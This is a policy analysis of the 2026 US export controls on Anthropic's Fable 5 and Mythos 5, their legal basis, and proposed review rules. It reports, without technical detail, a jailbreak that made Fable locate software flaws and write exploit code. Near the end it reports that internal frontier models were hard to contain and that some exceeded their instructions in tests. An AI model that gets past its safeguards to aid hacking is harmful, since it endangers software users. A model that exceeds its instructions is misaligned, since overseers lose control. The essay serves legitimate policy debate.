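*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for checking new models. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and choose those partners together with officials. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorized mandatory licensing.

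Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, before the framework existed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who say officials had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the new order.

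Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software flaws its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

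An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

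### The case for the order and the case against it

The government never published its technical evidence, so its position is known only from letters, posts and anonymous officials. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get past the guardrails between Fable and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

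Anthropic responded that, as described earlier, weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, is open-weight, so attackers could already have done all this without an Anthropic account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. The security professionals' open letter made a similar argument.

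An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. That is a fair description of the underlying model, but the Amazon report was about what Fable would do for a member of the public. The better argument for the government is that a narrow bypass might lead to a universal one, and three days after launch nobody could rule that out. That could have justified extra testing, and perhaps a short pause during it. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use, had to be withdrawn too.

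A second reported motive explains that better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, relying partly on the Washington Post, describe a dispute over the Glasswing list. The government had approved 111 organizations, Anthropic then added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

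If that was the main worry, a better classifier on Fable could not have addressed it, and Anthropic spent its first days arguing about the wrong thing. Such confusion is likely when a government keeps its reasons private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by stating publicly what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and whether other models faced the same treatment.

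The legal basis was also uncertain. US export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But people who use Fable send questions and get answers, and never see the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. It points out that the same rules exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with enough work. This weakens an argument Commerce could have made, that access is a release because users can copy a model through distillation. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible for the weights and arguably for some dangerous answers, but much less clear for all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. One company sued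 on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### A rule the platform could not apply

Americans lost access even though Lutnick's letter did not order Anthropic to cut them off. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, and a platform can enforce a rule only if it can observe what the rule depends on.

A platform can usually identify the country a connection comes from, and Anthropic already blocked some countries, but a connection doesn't show the user's nationality. A German engineer working in Ohio connects from the same place as the American at the next desk. Collecting passports from everyone would have taken far longer than an evening, and Anthropic says the recalled model had reached hundreds of millions of people.

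The rule was even harder to apply to business customers. If a software firm sends requests from 500 programmers through one API key, Anthropic sees only one customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the rule could also cover a foreign contractor who never logs in to Claude but uses an internal tool that calls it, or an autonomous agent that passes such a person's work to the model. Only the customer could identify those people, and most customers had never had a reason to. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have kept some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak from using the model.

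Switching everything off was the only safe way to comply, because mistakes carried criminal penalties and could not otherwise be avoided. The result was a total ban, although nobody had weighed the case for one. It took a tool from defenders in allied countries. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that this was exactly the time they were supposed to be using it.

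Officials could have avoided this by first asking what the platform could check. It could roughly identify the subject of a request and check whether an organization was on a list. The government might have asked Anthropic to send more of Fable's cybersecurity requests to the weaker model for a few weeks and to cut off particular organizations' access to Mythos. The episode ended with measures close to these two.

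### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Access now depended on whether an organization was on the list rather than on a user's nationality, a rule Anthropic could apply within days. For a few days, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, was available to these organizations while the public version remained unavailable.

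Fable needed a different solution because nobody can list its users. Anthropic trained the stricter classifier described earlier, CAISI tested it, and on June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

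It is hard to say which test Anthropic had passed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks had said the administration wanted the restriction lifted once the company patched the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. When the controls ended, it was unclear what had changed the government's mind, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A company can patch one technique in two weeks, but requiring perfect security would have kept Fable off the market indefinitely.

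Other governments mostly noticed that Washington could turn the models off, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the US approach as volatile but said many allies would probably welcome the reversal.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. There were roughly 20, whom OpenAI didn't name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's own wording was milder than "Trump-approved". It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

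OpenAI's own framework did not call for this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, stayed below the "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of exploits but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI accepted that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave that as one reason for a phased release. But it objected to the government's role in choosing who got access first, because this "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders".

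CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions before releasing it publicly on July 9. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

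The official was formally right, since the June 2 order does not authorize licensing. But the government had just taken a competitor's best products off the market in an afternoon. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI will have considered this when deciding whether to "volunteer", which seems hard to dispute. A request from a government that can do this works much like a license requirement, except that the company has no published criteria to meet and nothing to appeal against. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, also warned that restricting access to American models endangered the country's strategy in the AI race.

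In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials were taking over the choice of partners altogether. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, a program called Gold Eagle would require companies to get Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. The June 2 order provides for officials and developers to select partners together, but it doesn't explain what happens when they disagree.

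One good reason to involve a government is that it may know an applicant is a front for a foreign army, which Anthropic can't learn from a business registration. This supports letting officials object to particular applicants, with some way for the applicant to respond. It is a weaker argument for having officials write the whole list of approved applicants, because they know less than the developers about which companies maintain the code everyone else depends on, and every company left out will suspect that the decision was political.

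### A private rulebook and an audit without a standard

The 60 days ended at the start of August. That week the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and settled on a voluntary review framework, which it did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. On September 9 a coalition asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

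Test questions may need to stay secret, because developers could train on them and some would describe real attacks. But these reasons don't apply to the review procedure. If the procedure is secret, a small company can't prepare for the review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have treated two similar models alike.

On September 29 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

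The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards. Until the end of January, an AI auditor can check little more than whether a company follows its own framework, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. That check has some value, since a developer that quietly skipped a promised test would have to explain why. But the companies also choose the auditors, and an auditor that recommends too many restrictions may lose the contract. Having a public body assign auditors, or at least publish their findings, would make the audits more credible.

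Amazon's role in June shows what can happen when an outside tester has no clear rules. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud, and builds competing models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hurt it. It sensibly reported the flaw to Anthropic, and its chief executive then described the flaw to a cabinet member by telephone. With a severity scale and an agreed reporting channel, the finding would probably have gone to CAISI, which could have repeated the test on other models before anyone drafted a letter.

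### What the European Union requires

The EU has the kind of published law that the American process lacks. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes for any model above the training threshold mentioned earlier. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

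The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in court.

In a case like Amazon's, the Commission would have had to act under a law the developer could read in advance, which is much better than a letter with a 90-minute warning. But the Act doesn't define how much hacking ability justifies a restriction or set a test for when a recalled model may return. It also protects only the European market, and a European hospital that relied on Fable in June lost it because of a decision the Commission had no part in.

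### Tests for ending or tightening a restriction

Four kinds of evidence should each change a different part of a restriction. The table compares them with what companies and governments have put in writing.

| Evidence | What should follow | Written commitments |
|---|---|---|
| A free model can do the same | End the restriction on that ability | OpenAI's framework permits weaker safeguards in a similar case but does not require them |
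| Safeguards pass outside testing | Open the protected version to the public | Anthropic promises government testers early access; nobody has published a pass mark |
| Users have installed the patches | Give more people the flaw-finding ability | Neither the June 2 order nor Anthropic's June commitments link access to patching |
| Someone misuses the model | Tighten access to that ability or for that group | Anthropic must report malicious activity, and Commerce may reimpose controls; EU law requires incident reports |

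The first test follows from marginal risk and is the most decisive. If Anthropic's results are right, the Amazon technique did not justify the June order under this test. The official's "Mythos bar" is also weak under this test because it sets a fixed level of ability. That made some sense in June, when only a few companies could reach that level. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached it for breaking into networks, and a rule that still required government review of every American model at that level would mainly delay those models.

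Of the companies discussed here, only OpenAI has something like this test in writing. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether they are met, and a customer who thinks a restriction no longer serves its purpose can't invoke them.

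Outside testing justifies opening a version with safeguards, like Fable, but not the version without them. The tester needs to set the pass mark beforehand. It could be that a named team, given a fixed number of hours, finds no jailbreak above a certain level on the severity scale. Every model would fail a requirement that nobody finds any jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to both its models and their safeguards when a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to assign staff to help them. This commitment provides for testing but doesn't cover what happens if a model fails.

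Patching progress is relevant to when restrictions on a model's ability to find software flaws should end, but hardly relevant to restrictions on biology. The June 2 order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and Anthropic agreed to take part, so someone should soon have data on how many flaws have been patched. Maintainers have patched the flaws on Anthropic's public list so slowly that a rule requiring 90% of them to be patched might never be satisfied. It would be better to track patches to the most important software, such as the Linux kernel and the main browsers, and to stop waiting for patches once a free model can find the remaining flaws anyway.

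Misuse should lead to a tighter restriction only when the model gave the attacker help that free models could not. If a thief uses Fable to write a phishing email, closing the account is enough. If an attacker uses it to write an exploit that no free model could produce, the developer has reason to restrict that ability for everyone until it understands how the attacker got through. Lutnick reserved the right to act if "circumstances change", a condition broad enough to cover both cases and almost any other.

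A deadline would make all these tests more useful. A restriction on hacking capabilities could lapse after three months unless the decider publishes fresh evidence for it. Free models have been catching up in hacking after roughly six months, so most of these restrictions would be renewed once or twice. If a free model catches up at a random point between reviews, the restriction outlasts its purpose by about six weeks on average, which is tolerable. Biology needs a longer interval, perhaps a year, because the evidence changes more slowly and a mistake could be far worse. Requiring the decider to justify each renewal would at least prevent a restriction from continuing because nobody had looked at it.

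### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

This assumes that a developer wants to release its model. On November 24, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

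Keeping a model internal would be the most complete restriction possible, and it would keep the model from criminals unless it was stolen. It would protect much less against a model that exceeds its instructions, as some of OpenAI's models did during the company's own tests. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

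Keeping a model for internal use also leaves the decision to restrict it with the company that gains most from the restriction. A company whose best model speeds up its own research gets further ahead of competitors who can't buy the model, and defenders get no benefit. Critics made that complaint about Fable's limit on AI development, and it would apply more strongly to a whole model. Outsiders would also stop finding the model's faults, as Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because it was on sale.

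Most of the existing rules take effect only when a developer releases a model. The June 2 order gives the government 30 days before a planned release to trusted partners, so the period never starts if no release is planned. The EU's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and a recital to the Act indicates that purely internal use doesn't count if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use its most dangerous model internally for a year with less outside scrutiny than it would get for selling a weaker one. Tying the review to the first large-scale internal use would close that gap, and the auditors due by the end of December could begin with internal use if their contracts cover unreleased models.
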